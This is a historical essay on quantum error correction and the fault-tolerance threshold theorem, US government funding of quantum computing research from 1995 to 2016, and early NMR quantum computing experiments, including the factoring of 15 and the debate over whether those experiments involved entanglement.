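Sixteen strings pass all three checks. The quantum version encodes the logical 0 as an equal superposition of the eight strings with an even number of 1s, and the logical 1 as an equal superposition of the eight with an odd number. Applying a Hadamard gate to each of the seven qubits produces a superposition of the same sixteen strings, so the same three checks can find phase errors. Andrew Steane in Oxford and Shor found this code independently. Shor and his colleague Robert Calderbank, and Steane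 separately, extended the method to a large family of codes that each combine two classical codes. Steane called producing such states "a demanding task", and the first experimental demonstration of quantum error correction came only in 1998, according to Physics.

Teams at Los Alamos and IBM then searched by computer for smaller codes and found ones with five qubits. Each qubit can suffer a flip, a phase error or both, so five qubits have fifteen possible single errors. Including no error at all, that makes sixteen cases, which matches the sixteen possible results of four yes-or-no checks. The two teams' codes looked different but turned out to be equivalent, and nobody understood their structure. Shor used a software package to calculate the size of the code's symmetry group and got 5,160,960. His colleague Neil Sloane had just found a group of the same size in an apparently unrelated problem,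 and the two groups were the same.

The connection led to the theory of stabilizer codes, which Daniel Gottesman discovered at the same time. The theory describes a code by the checks that its states pass, which avoids writing out all the amplitudes. Each independent check removes one qubit's worth of freedom, and the remaining freedom holds data. Nine qubits with eight checks, seven with six and five with four all leave one logical qubit. The theory made finding a new code mostly an algebra problem.

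### Repairs with faulty tools

All of this assumed that the gates doing the correction were perfect. Haroche and Raimond, who knew about the new codes when they wrote their article, objected to this assumption. They called the codes "watchdog" strategies and argued that any lapse in detection would lose coherence and any imperfect correction would cause further errors. They thought the codes would become exceedingly difficult to use with more than a few gates unless someone discovered new physics.

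Shor had addressed this problem three months earlier in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (1996), where he thanked Landauer and Unruh for their scepticism, "which in part motivated this work". Fault tolerance means computing reliably with unreliable parts by correcting errors faster than they build up. A code that can repair one error per block fails if a single faulty gate damages two qubits in the same block, so the circuits have to keep errors from spreading.

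Measuring a syndrome can spread errors. In the simple method, one extra qubit interacts with several data qubits in turn. A controlled-NOT gate carries bit flips from its control to its target and phase errors from its target to its control, so a phase error on the extra qubit can reach every data qubit it interacts with afterwards. Shor replaced the extra qubit with a group of qubits in the state 000…0 + 111…1, one for each data qubit in the check. Each data qubit then interacts only with its own partner. The computer can test this state before using it, and can repeat the whole measurement in case the result is wrong.

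Gates are another problem, because decoding a logical qubit to use it would leave it unprotected. For some gates, including the Hadamard and the controlled-NOT, the solution is simple with codes like Steane's. A controlled-NOT between two encoded qubits can be done by applying one between the first physical qubits of the two blocks, another between the second qubits, and so on. A fault then damages at most one qubit in each block, which the code can correct. But these gates, called Clifford gates, aren't enough, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them.

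One more gate is enough, and Shor chose the Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. He prepared three extra logical qubits in an equal superposition of 000, 010, 100 and 111. This state is in effect a table of the gate's results, because the third digit is 1 only when the first two are. The computer tests the state before combining it with the data, using Clifford gates and measurements, so the difficult and error-prone part happens away from the data.

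With these methods, a calculation of t gates could tolerate an error rate of about 1/(log t)⁴ per gate, up to a constant factor, where earlier estimates required 1/t. Going from a billion gates to a trillion made the requirement about three times stricter, instead of a thousand times. But longer calculations still needed better gates, so Shor hadn't shown what he wanted to show, that some fixed error rate would be low enough for calculations of any length.

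### The threshold theorem

Others closed this gap within months. John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, gives the order of events in *Reliable Quantum Computers* (1997). In August 1996 Emanuel Knill and Raymond Laflamme showed that a qubit can be stored for any length of time if the error rate is below a certain level. The Caltech group quickly realized that Shor's gates would extend this result from storage to computation. Knill, Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek at Los Alamos, Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or in Jerusalem, and Kitaev reached similar conclusions. The Los Alamos group's first paper on the subject, *Threshold Accuracy for Quantum Computation*, appeared in October, and Aharonov and Ben-Or followed in November with *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*.

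The main idea is concatenation, which Shor had used once to combine his two three-qubit codes. A concatenated code can encode a qubit in seven others, then each of those in seven more, and so on. At each level, a block fails only if at least two of its parts fail together. If there are c pairs of places where two faults would ruin the block, its error rate is about c × p², where p is the error rate of the parts. This is lower than p as long as p is below 1/c, which is the error threshold.

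Take a threshold of 1%, so that c is 100, and hardware with an error rate of 0.1%:

| Levels of code | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Error rate per logical operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

With three levels, a billion operations would all succeed about nine times out of ten. A fourth level takes 2,401 qubits and lowers the error rate to 10⁻¹⁸, enough for a calculation a hundred million times longer. These counts leave out the qubits used for the checks and for preparing special states, which can easily outnumber the data qubits. If the hardware has an error rate of 2%, the same formula gives 4% after one level and 16% after two, so adding more qubits increases the error rate.

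The theorem says that if the error rate is below the threshold, one can run a quantum computation of any length with as small a chance of failure as one likes, and the cost in qubits and time grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length. The proofs relied on several assumptions about the noise and the machine:

- The error rate of each part stays the same as the machine gets larger.
- Faults occur at random and independently of each other. Aharonov and Ben-Or could weaken this somewhat. It is enough if the chance of faults at any k chosen places is at most pᵏ, and an adversary may then decide what happens to the damaged qubits.
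- The machine can work on many qubits at once. If it applied only one gate at a time, the waiting qubits would decay before it got round to correcting them.
- It can bring in fresh qubits, set to a known value, throughout the calculation. Without them, the number of qubits needed grows exponentially.

Knill, Laflamme and Zurek also relied on an accurate ordinary computer to interpret the syndromes. Aharonov and Ben-Or had the noisy quantum circuit interpret them itself, with no measurements until the end. They also proved the theorem for machines in which only neighbouring qubits can interact, though with a lower threshold.

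Their estimate of the threshold was about 10⁻⁶, or one error in a million operations. This corresponds to c = 1,000,000 in the formula above, and a procedure with only about 1,400 operations contains about a million pairs of operations. Estimates rose as people found better methods. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* (2007) cites numerical studies that put the threshold for a scheme by Knill above 1%.

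Kitaev also found a way to do without the levels. In his toric code of 1997, the physical qubits sit on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined to form the surface of a doughnut. Each check involves only four neighbouring qubits, either those around a square or those that meet at a corner. A row of flipped qubits makes the checks fail only at its two ends. To repair it, the computer flips a chain of qubits that joins those ends. The chain need not follow the original row, because flips that form a small closed loop leave the encoded data unchanged. Only a loop that goes all the way round the doughnut changes the data, and on a larger grid it takes more errors to make the computer complete such a loop by mistake.

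Kitaev hoped that a suitable material might do the checking by itself. Its lowest energy states would be the states of the code, errors would take energy to create, and gates would consist of moving particle-like disturbances, called anyons, around each other. Preskill's slides *How Peter Shor Changed Physics* (2024) quote Kitaev describing such a computer as "fault-tolerant by its physical nature". Nobody knew of a material that would do this, but a flat version of the code later became the standard design for error correction on ordinary qubits.

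### From impossible to very hard

Opinion changed quickly. "Just a few years ago it was thought that a Quantum Computer was impossible", Laflamme told the *New York Times* in February 1997, according to *Quantum Computers*, a mailing-list post from the time. Landauer still doubted that a practical machine would ever exist. But experimenters now had a figure to aim for, though a very uncertain one, and reason to think that reaching it would be enough.

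The uncertainty is clear from the reply to Haroche and Raimond. Monroe and Wineland (1996), in *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*, reported Shor's guess that error correction would work once R reached some value between 10⁴ and 10⁸, whatever the length of the calculation. In their own experiment R was about 10. They said they had built the apparatus with the least effort that would show the effect, and called the remaining difficulties "technical, not fundamental". Haroche and Raimond disagreed with exactly that phrase. They replied that decoherence grows exponentially with the size of the system, and that the codes would overload experiments that were already very difficult. They expected time to settle the argument, perhaps within a decade. (Haroche and Wineland shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 2012, when it was still not settled.)

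Monroe and Wineland had the better case logically. Haroche and Raimond's figure of 4 × 10¹¹ applied only to a machine without error correction, and a threshold theorem removes the need for R to grow with the calculation. The proofs also allowed for errors in the correcting gates, so the general worry that correction adds errors was no longer decisive. But a theorem about a noise model can't show that real devices fit the model. For example, a disturbance that hits many qubits at once violates the assumption that errors are independent, and later sceptics have concentrated on this point. *Resilient Quantum Computation* (1997), the Los Alamos group's longer treatment, called the sources of noise it covered "physically reasonable" and left open whether anyone could build such a machine in practice. Nor did anyone know how many qubits or how much time a calculation of a specific size would need.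 Shor's analysis described how the overhead grows for very long calculations, and he wrote that someone still had to work out those figures.

In *Peter Shor Saved Quantum Computing. Nobody Read the Fine Print*, Amit Hagar argues that the theorem turned a question of principle into one of degree, and that this made government funding possible while the caveats were forgotten. The first claim seems right, but the timing of the funding fits the second less well, because two military research offices had paid for the Boulder gate before Shor published even his first error-correcting code.

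## What the NSA, DARPA and the NSF paid for, 1995–2016

The grants behind the Boulder gate came just as a larger funder, the National Security Agency (NSA), was entering the field. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, so Shor's algorithm mattered to both parts of its work. *National Security Drives Quantum Computer Research*, an article by Seffers from about 2010, quotes Barry Barker, then the NSA's technical director for quantum computing, as saying that the agency started in the mid-1990s, doing some of the research itself and paying universities for more.

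The NSA's regular partner was the Army Research Office, which gives grants to outside researchers. By 2002 the two were reviewing their quantum computing projects every year in Nashville, together with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, and the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research fund for the intelligence agencies. They had no national policy to follow. The NSA had been funding the work for about fourteen years when a White House council made the first official policy recommendations on the subject in 2009 (Scholten, Williams and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers*).

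### Was DARPA first?

DARPA (2020) gives a different account of this history. It describes a five-year programme called Quantum Information Science and Technology (QuIST), which the agency launched in 2001 with large companies, 11 universities, military laboratories and NIST. DARPA claims that no earlier research effort had focused on what quantum information and quantum networks could mean for critical defence and national problems.

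Code-breaking is a national problem, and the NSA had been working on it for years. In October 1999 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited about 100 scientists and engineers to Arlington, Virginia, to discuss its own role in quantum information science. The workshop's report, *Quantum Information Science*, says that the US, mainly through the NSA, had "taken the lead in the effort to develop a large-scale quantum computer". Henry Everitt of the Army Research Office gave a talk at the workshop on what other US agencies were doing, and the list of attendees includes two people from DARPA. DARPA began supporting quantum computing at Caltech in the 1990s.

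The NSA was mainly interested in quantum computers, but DARPA also paid for a network that distributed secret keys by quantum methods, as in BB84. The network went into full operation in October 2003 at the laboratories of the contractor BBN. Defense Industry Daily's *Schrodinger's Contracts* calls it the first of its kind.

Several NSF divisions already supported projects in the field, but the agency had no programme for it, which the participants saw as a gap. They wrote that most of the spectacular advances so far had come from individual "zealots" working without dedicated support, and sometimes against active discouragement. Young researchers with new doctorates were leaving because they couldn't find stable funding. Europe was far ahead in the broader foundations of the subject, and the participants believed that mission agencies had not provided stable, long-term support and could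 not do so. They asked the NSF for a permanent programme that would spend most of its money on individuals and small groups following their curiosity, with topics "beyond the Shor" such as precise measurement and quantum networks.

These people were asking a funder for money, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But their description of the mission agencies fits the documents those agencies issued a few years later. Within about a year of the workshop, the NSF was helping to fund an institute at Caltech.

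### Four kinds of grant

In June 2004 the Army office and ARDA issued a call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2004). Everitt was the contact for the Army and Mark Heiligman for ARDA. Heiligman had attended the 1999 workshop as an NSA employee and still used an NSA e-mail address in 2004, so ARDA and the NSA were hardly separate customers. They offered four kinds of grant:

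| Purpose | Who and for how long | Expected cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing one kind of qubit | A team of experimenters and theorists, four years | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Trying out a new kind of qubit | One or two investigators, one to three years | Under $300,000 |
| Quantum algorithms | Theorists, up to three years | Under $200,000 |
| Adding a student to a project | One US citizen, three years | Under $50,000 |

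Under the terms of the large grants, each team had to propose yearly milestones and the measurements that would show whether it had met them. The agencies would inspect the laboratory in the second year. If the team had missed its milestones, they would pay only its students' expenses in the third year and then end the project.

The agencies no longer accepted separate proposals to answer one open question about an established kind of qubit, develop a technique for it, or measure one of its properties. Researchers could do such work inside a large team or apply elsewhere. A year or two earlier, a physicist with a good question about ion traps but no plan for a computer would have qualified. The NSF workshop had expected this kind of narrowing from mission agencies. The smaller grants were still open to untested ideas that might lead to a new kind of machine.

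The agencies told theorists applying for algorithm grants to assume that a fully working quantum computer already existed. Applicants had to compare any new algorithm with the best classical one for the same problem and count everything it used, including qubits, gates, memory, classical computing before and after the quantum part, and repeated runs. This made it harder to claim a speed-up by leaving out a slow step. The agencies invited algorithms for hard problems in number theory, geometry, optimization and several other fields. They were equally willing to pay for proofs of what a quantum computer could not do, which are as useful as attacks to an agency that protects codes. The Army office and the NSA issued further calls for algorithms for January 2009 and in 2012, the latter titled *Development of Quantum Computing Algorithms*.

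The student grants were meant to bring US citizens into the field. The supervisor could be a foreigner and the university abroad, but a student who left quantum computing lost the fellowship, and any unspent money went back to the government. Gil Herrera, the NSA's director of research, later estimated that the agency had funded "hundreds if not thousands of PhD students" in quantum and related fields, according to MeriTalk.

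Herrera also said that most of the major advances in quantum computing are rooted in NSA funding. One of his examples comes from Yale, where Michel Devoret and Robert Schoelkopf were building qubits from superconducting circuits. The student newspaper article *In Yale labs some research is for the government* (Yale Daily News, 2003) described their work as one of dozens of Yale programmes with grants from the defence or energy departments, and said the army wanted the technology first. MeriTalk reported that Herrera credited the NSA and Yale with the "transmission of qubits", almost certainly a mishearing of "transmon qubits". The transmon is a superconducting qubit that the Yale group designed in 2007, and IBM and Google built their machines on it.

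Herrera's claim is plausible for hardware but much weaker for theory, since Shor's algorithm and the first error-correcting codes came from people whom Bell Labs, IBM and universities employed for other reasons. The agencies paid to turn those results into a field with laboratories and students.

### DiVincenzo's criteria

An agency that pays for several competing kinds of qubit needs some way to compare them. An ion trap and a superconducting circuit have almost no parts in common, so comparing components doesn't help. David DiVincenzo of IBM instead listed what any quantum computer must be able to do, whatever it is made of. His list has five requirements for computing:

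1. The physicists understand the qubits well, and can add more of them without the cost growing exponentially.
2. The machine can set all its qubits to a simple known state, such as all 0s.
3. The qubits keep their quantum information for much longer than a gate takes.
4. The available gates are enough to build any quantum computation.
5. The machine can measure a chosen qubit without reading the others.

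Two more requirements apply if the computer will be part of a network. It must be able to transfer information between its stationary qubits and "flying" ones, usually photons, and the flying qubits must arrive with their states intact.

The third requirement concerns the ratio R, which Haroche and Raimond had argued about with the Boulder group, and it is hard to satisfy together with the others. A qubit that interacts with nothing keeps its information for a long time, but it can't take part in a two-qubit gate or be measured. The machine needs qubits that barely interact with their surroundings but respond strongly to each other and to the controls, and the experimenter must be able to switch the measuring device on and off.

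Meeting all five requirements doesn't guarantee a useful machine. For example, the list doesn't specify how much longer the information must last, which depends on the error threshold. Scholten and colleagues give a second version of the list for logical qubits. Its third requirement is that the code reduces errors far below those of the physical qubits, and that larger codes reduce them further.

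### A timetable by the people who had to meet it

ARDA used the criteria in *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). Eighteen researchers, among them DiVincenzo, Wineland, Vazirani and Ekert, first met to plan it in La Jolla, California, in January 2002. Richard Hughes of Los Alamos chaired the group, which published a first version that December and a revised one in April 2004.

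The panel rated each kind of hardware on its promise and its progress. To rate promise, it marked each DiVincenzo requirement with one of three colours, depending on whether researchers had shown they could meet it, had only proposed a way, or knew of no workable way. To rate progress, it used a ladder of experiments, from making a single qubit to running simple algorithms on three to ten logical qubits. Most of the field was still working with single qubits. The two ratings could differ widely. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the nuclei of molecules as qubits, was well up the ladder but had poor prospects of growing much larger. Some solid-state qubits had hardly started but looked easier to make in large numbers.

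The panel agreed unanimously that it was too early to pick winners, and added that the best technology might not have been invented yet. The unanimity calls for some caution, because the members worked on the competing technologies and few of them could have gained from a shorter list. Wineland, for instance, edited the summary on ion traps, and David Cory of MIT edited the one on magnetic resonance. But they were right, since the transmon came three years after the revised version.

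The panel set goals for 2007 and 2012. By 2007, researchers were to store one logical qubit in several physical ones, correct it repeatedly, and transfer its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. The panel thought this would take about ten physical qubits. By 2012, with about 50 physical qubits, researchers were to use a concatenated code and perform every operation needed for a simple fault-tolerant algorithm on several logical qubits. A machine of that size would be close to the limit of what an ordinary computer could simulate.

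| Goal | Target | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a logical qubit repeatedly | 2007 | 2021 |
| Transfer its state accurately to other qubits | 2007 | 2024 |
| Approach the limit of classical simulation | 2012 | 2019 |
| Run a simple algorithm on several fault-tolerant logical qubits | 2012 | Not by February 2024 |

These dates depend on how strictly one reads the goals. In 2011 an Innsbruck group repeatedly corrected errors in three ions, but only phase errors. The 2021 date is for a Honeywell experiment that corrected both phase errors and flips with Steane's seven-qubit code, on a machine with ten qubits, the number the panel had expected. The 2019 date is for Google's 53-qubit processor. The last row follows Scholten and colleagues, who in early 2024 still expected such a demonstration "in the near future" and described the logical-qubit experiments so far as first steps.

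The full five-year goal took about 22 years from the first meeting. The panel had called its goals attainable, but it described them as a desired outcome and not a prediction, and wrote that nobody can schedule breakthroughs in basic science. In 2004 ARDA's panel considered whether a faster timetable was possible, and decided against it only because a narrower path might divert money from better ideas.

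One reason for the delay is that building ten qubits is much easier than building ten good ones. *Theory Component of the Quantum Information Processing and Quantum Computing Roadmap* (Lloyd, DiVincenzo and colleagues, 2004) put the error threshold for the best known methods at between one error in 1,000 operations and one in 10,000. Experiments were still far from that. Lloyd, DiVincenzo and colleagues hoped that theorists could eventually raise the threshold to about one in 100, which would help as much as making the gates at least ten times more accurate.

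The funders seem to have been less optimistic than their panel. Their call of June 2004 came out two months after the revised roadmap, and a four-year project under it would have finished around 2009. The Army office and ARDA asked for at least the design of a logical qubit, with experiments that removed the main obstacles to making one. According to the roadmap, somebody should have made one by about 2007. Applicants still had to link their milestones to the roadmap, so researchers who would apply for the grants had helped write the standard for judging applications, and almost everybody would miss it.

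### Sums, and gaps in the record

DARPA spent its money differently. Its known contracts after QuIST are few and large, as the announcements that Defense Industry Daily collected show:

| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2007 | DARPA to HRL Laboratories | $75.2 million |
| March 2007 | DARPA to BBN, addition to a contract | $14 million |
| May 2007 | DARPA to HRL, addition | $6.9 million |
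| April 2009 | DARPA to HRL | $40.2 million |
| June 2009 | DARPA to BBN, option for further work | $10.3 million |
| June 2012 | IARPA to Raytheon BBN | $2.2 million |

The first HRL contract funded two years of work on military uses of quantum information science. It was for about $37 million a year, enough to pay for 37 of the Army's largest projects. DARPA had invited six bids. The last award came from IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, which had taken over ARDA's role. It funded software tools to model a whole quantum computer, so that the government could judge more realistically which research was worth paying for.

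In 2015 the Defense Department gave three military laboratories $45 million over three years for a prototype quantum network with memory, according to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Quantum Research*. This award brings the listed sums to about $194 million. That figure is not a reliable total for the period, because HRL's two main awards have the same contract number and may overlap, and the list leaves out all the Army's grants.

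The most important figures are missing. The Army's call gives the expected cost of each grant but not the number of grants or the size of the programme, and Barker gave no sums for the NSA's spending in the 1990s. DARPA's account of QuIST contains no budget, and the NSF workshop didn't propose one. Readers can only estimate what the US spent on quantum computing between 1995 and 2004, when the field grew from a few theorists into a network of laboratories.

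The sources show that the Army Research Office and the NSA kept issuing joint calls throughout, while DARPA's computing contracts had ended by about 2012. DARPA's work on atomic clocks and sensors continued, and the agency later returned to quantum computers with a programme to benchmark them. Ligon (2026) reports in *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative* that the Army office and the NSA announced another programme in June 2026.

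### What the NSA wanted to know

Barker told Seffers that the NSA's interest was defensive. The agency protects military and intelligence computers, so it has to understand how likely a quantum computer is and what threat it would pose. Herrera gave a similar answer to people who ask why the government would pay for something that could "break the internet". Otherwise, he said, the NSA couldn't tell policymakers when to change.

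If a document must stay secret for thirty years and a code-breaking machine might exist in twenty, its owner needs a new code now. In 2004, the roadmap's theory chapter said quantum computers might be "a decade or two away" and called for cryptographers to start designing replacements for the threatened codes immediately. It also noted that once such computers exist, people will stop using the codes that Shor's algorithm breaks, which makes the algorithm much less valuable.

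Reading the journals would not have told the NSA much in 1995, because hardly anybody was doing experiments. An agency that wanted to know whether ions or superconductors could work had to pay somebody to try them. But the same grants brought the threat closer, and the published results helped other governments as well. The research also did not show when a practical machine would arrive. Around 2010 Barker said that one was probably "many decades away" and that "guess" was a better word for this than "estimate". The theorists had suggested a shorter wait six years earlier.

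The defensive explanation is also incomplete. In early 2014 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Seeking to Develop Quantum Computing*, they placed the agency's quantum research in a $79.7 million programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets". Quantum research was only part of that programme, so the sum is an upper limit on what the programme spent on it. The article concluded that the aim was to crack codes, and the programme's name supports this. But the agency has always had to protect codes as well as break them, and much of the research would be the same for either task. An experiment that shows how to build a better qubit helps an attacker, and it also helps a defender estimate how long current encryption will stay secure.

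The NSA seems to have kept its internal work secret but not the outside research it funded. The calls for proposals, the roadmap and the university groups' results were public. The agency also worked closely with the Laboratory for Physical Sciences at the University of Maryland, and the 2004 call listed e-mail addresses there and at the NSA for government laboratories, which couldn't receive the public grants. Little of what the agency concluded from this work is public, including its estimates of when a code-breaking machine might be built.

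### Glickman's explanation

The historian Susannah Glickman doubts that the stated reasons are enough. As a mathematics student, she wrote about algorithms for quantum computers and wondered why anyone would do this for machines that might never exist. Her Columbia doctoral thesis tries to answer that question. In *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, Crease divides her answer into two parts.

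Scientists and politicians had long argued that technology follows a natural course and that a country that fails to keep up will lose power. The semiconductor industry made this argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s and Japan in the 1980s. The best evidence for it was Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Glickman argues that the law came true partly because companies and governments planned and invested as if it had to. In *Susannah Glickman* (Pugliese 2026), she says that by the end of the 1990s the law had become "an ideology". Supporters of quantum computing could present their machine as the next step in technology's natural course.

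The other part is the size of the promises. Supporters said that quantum computers would break most codes, make unbreakable ones, and solve problems such as protein folding. Well-known physicists such as Feynman made these claims more credible to officials. Glickman wants to explain how such promises could support institutions for decades. She doesn't try to decide whether the promises were true, and she doesn't oppose speculative research.

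Some of the documents support her view. The 1999 workshop report begins its case for NSF money with national competitiveness and the end of Moore's law, which the participants expected in less than twenty years. The roadmap opens with a quotation from Feynman about shrinking bits to the size of atoms. The semiconductor industry had also used roadmaps for planning before quantum physicists did. Even the 1978 DARPA grant that supported Fredkin and Toffoli was officially for smaller, faster electronics.

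But her explanation works less well for the NSA. Moore's law was already famous in the 1980s, and Feynman and Deutsch had made their arguments, yet no agency set up a quantum computing programme. The NSA set one up soon after Shor showed that a quantum computer would break RSA. An agency responsible for codes had good reason to care about this whether or not it believed that technology has a natural course. The terms of the 2004 grants don't suggest that officials were carried away by a story either, since teams lost their funding after two years without results and officials paid theorists to find the machine's limits.

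The two explanations may apply to different funders. Shor's algorithm explains well who paid first and when, but not why the NSF should support quantum measurement or why the government's spending kept widening until Congress passed a national programme in 2018. Glickman's story about competition and the next step after the silicon chip is more convincing on both points. Crease writes that the US has invested tens of billions of dollars, far more than the known awards before 2016, so most of the spending Glickman has to explain probably came later.

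Participants' accounts aren't enough to establish how the NSA weighed these reasons at the start. Barker and Herrera spoke for the agency long after the decision, and the researchers knew only what their funders told them. Glickman relies partly on interviews because, as she told Pugliese, so much about the national security state is "not public". The NSA's internal justification for its first quantum computing grants would be the best evidence.

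## Computing with nuclear magnetic resonance, 1997–2003

ARDA's panel rated nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) high for progress but doubted that the technology could grow much further. Chemists use NMR to work out the structure of molecules, so laboratories could buy the equipment ready-made. Between 1997 and 2001, NMR groups went from two qubits to seven and ran most of the algorithms that theorists had proposed for small machines. Their work also started a dispute about whether these machines were quantum computers.

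### A molecule as a register

Some atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen and fluorine, act as tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, each has two energy levels, one aligned with the field and one against it. These levels serve as 0 and 1. A molecule with several such nuclei is a register of qubits, and a liquid sample contains about 10²³ copies of the molecule.

A radio pulse at a nucleus's own frequency rotates its qubit, which gives all the single-qubit gates. Even two hydrogen nuclei in the same molecule usually differ in frequency by a few parts in a million, because the electrons around them differ, so a long enough pulse can rotate one without affecting the other. Two-qubit gates use the weak coupling between nuclei, which makes the frequency of one depend on whether the other is 0 or 1. If the experimenter waits a few milliseconds, the coupling shifts the phase of one qubit according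 to the state of the other, and pulses before and after the wait turn this shift into a controlled-NOT gate. The coupling never switches off, so when it isn't wanted the experimenter cancels it by flipping one nucleus halfway through a waiting period, which makes the second half undo the shift from the first. NMR chemists had used this technique for years, in sequences of hundreds of pulses.

Nuclei interact so little with their surroundings that a superposition can last for seconds. Gershenfeld and Chuang estimated in *Bulk Spin-Resonance Quantum Computation* (1997) that a few thousand gates might be run before the superposition decayed, compared with about ten for the Boulder ion.

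A coil around the sample picks up the combined signal of all the molecules, so the readout is an average. This is a problem for Shor's algorithm, where the molecules end up with different random multiples of 1/r, r being the period, and the average of these gives little information about r. Gershenfeld and Chuang solved this by having every molecule also do the last classical step, calculating r from its fraction, so that they all hold the same answer.

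### Making a warm liquid look cold

An algorithm has to start from a known state, but at room temperature the nuclei are almost evenly divided between 0 and 1, with a surplus of 0s of only about 2 in 100,000, and nobody can cool a liquid enough to line them all up. Gershenfeld and Chuang found a way to use the small surplus, as did Cory, Fahmy and Havel (1997), in *Ensemble quantum computing by NMR spectroscopy*. Both groups prepared what became known as a pseudo-pure state:

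(1 − ε) × random noise + ε × the wanted state

Random noise here means that every string of bits is equally likely. No gate can change this noise, and it produces no signal because as many nuclei point one way as the other. The coil therefore picks up only the second part, whose signal looks like that of a perfect quantum computer but is ε times as strong.

With two qubits, for example, the warm liquid contains slightly more molecules in 00 than in 01 or 10, and fewest in 11. The experimenter can run the program three times, rearranging the starting populations of 01, 10 and 11 so that each string has each population once, and add up the signals. Over the three runs, those strings are equally common, so only the surplus of 00 shows up in the summed signal.

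The drawback is that ε is small. With N qubits, each of the 2ᴺ strings accounts for about 1/2ᴺ of the molecules. The string of all 0s accounts for slightly more, by a factor of about 1 + αN, where α is the surplus for a single nucleus. So ε is about αN/2ᴺ, and each extra qubit nearly halves the signal. For α = 2 × 10⁻⁵, ε is 10⁻⁵ with two qubits, 2 × 10⁻⁷ with ten and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with twenty.

Gershenfeld and Chuang hoped for about ten qubits, and more if somebody found a way to cool the nuclei. Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani later showed how to concentrate the surplus of many nuclei in a few of them, which in principle avoids the exponential loss. But Schack and Caves noted in *Classical model for bulk-ensemble NMR quantum computation* (1999) that the benefit begins only at a billion or more qubits.

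### From one plus one to fifteen

The first demonstrations were modest. Winters reports in *The Year in Science* that Gershenfeld and Chuang's machine added one plus one in March 1997 and could search a list of seven telephone numbers by the end of the year. In 1998 *Experimental realization of a quantum algorithm* reported one of the first runs of a complete algorithm, and Jones and Mosca independently solved Deutsch's problem, which is to determine whether f(0) equals f(1). The first demonstration of error correction, which Physics credits to Cory and others, also used NMR.

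The best-known result came in 2001, when Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues at IBM and Stanford factored 15 (*Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*). Their qubits were five fluorine and two carbon nuclei in a molecule made to order. Three qubits held the exponent x and four held 7ˣ mod 15. The program took about 300 radio pulses and up to 0.72 seconds, and the group added the signals of 36 runs to obtain the pseudo-pure state. The exponent register ended in an equal mixture of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Because the register has eight possible values, a spacing of 2 means a period of 4, which gives the factors 3 and 5.

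The usual method requires eight qubits for the exponent. Three were enough because 7⁴ mod 15 is 1, so multiplying by 7⁴, 7⁸ and higher powers changes nothing. But anyone who has noticed this already knows the period. An ordinary computer works out the list 7, 7², 7⁴ before the quantum part begins, and the list reaches 1 exactly at the period whenever the period is a power of 2, as it always is for 15. For 33 and a = 5, the period is 10, so the corresponding list never reaches 1 and does not reveal the period. Vandersypen and colleagues could have used only two qubits for the exponent, but they added a third so that the experiment could in principle have shown a different period.

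Vandersypen and colleagues simplified the rest of the circuit as well. The multiplication starts from 1, so they replaced multiplying by 7 with adding 6. They left out a gate whose control qubit was sure to be 0, and two others that could not affect the exponent register. They compared this to the optimization that an ordinary compiler does, and some of it would be legitimate on a larger machine too. But finding such savings requires knowing what the qubits contain at each step, which soon becomes impossible when the number to be factored is large.

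The factors are therefore weak evidence. Two coin tosses would produce 0, 2, 4 and 6 with the right probabilities. The measured spectra are stronger evidence, because they agreed closely with a model of decoherence. The model had no adjustable parameters and used only two measured decay times for each nucleus. It explained most of the differences from a perfect run, so the pulses must have been accurate. An ordinary IBM computer simulated the whole experiment in a few minutes. Vandersypen and colleagues saw the value of the work in control and modelling, and wrote that it did not imply that the method could be scaled up.

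### Were the qubits entangled?

By then, physicists had been arguing for more than two years about what such experiments showed. In *Separability of very noisy mixed states and implications for NMR quantum computing*, Braunstein, Caves and colleagues (1998) had proved that none of the states used in NMR experiments up to that time was entangled.

The whole state can be unentangled even though the wanted part often is entangled. For example, a pair with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11, mixed with noise so that ε is 1/3, can also be made without any entanglement. A third of the molecules are prepared as 00 or 11 at random, and another third as ++ or −− at random. In the rest, one spin has amplitudes (1, i)/√2 and the other (1, −i)/√2, in random order. No measurement can distinguish the two samples, so saying that a fraction ε of the molecules is entangled is only one way to describe the liquid.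 More noise makes an unentangled description easier.

Braunstein and colleagues extended this to any state of N qubits. They wrote the state as a weighted sum of unentangled ones, in which each qubit has its own definite state. The weights for an entangled state can't all be positive, so they can't be probabilities. But random noise has the same positive weight everywhere, and if one sets this weight to 1, no state has a weight below −2^(2N−1). The weights of the mixture are therefore never negative as long as (1 − ε) − ε × 2^(2N−1) is at least zero, that is, if

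ε ≤ 1/(1 + 2^(2N−1))

The table compares this bound with the ε that an NMR experiment would have if α is 2 × 10⁻⁵:

| Qubits | ε in an experiment | Never entangled if ε is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/9, or 0.11 |
| 7 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/8,193, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 14 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

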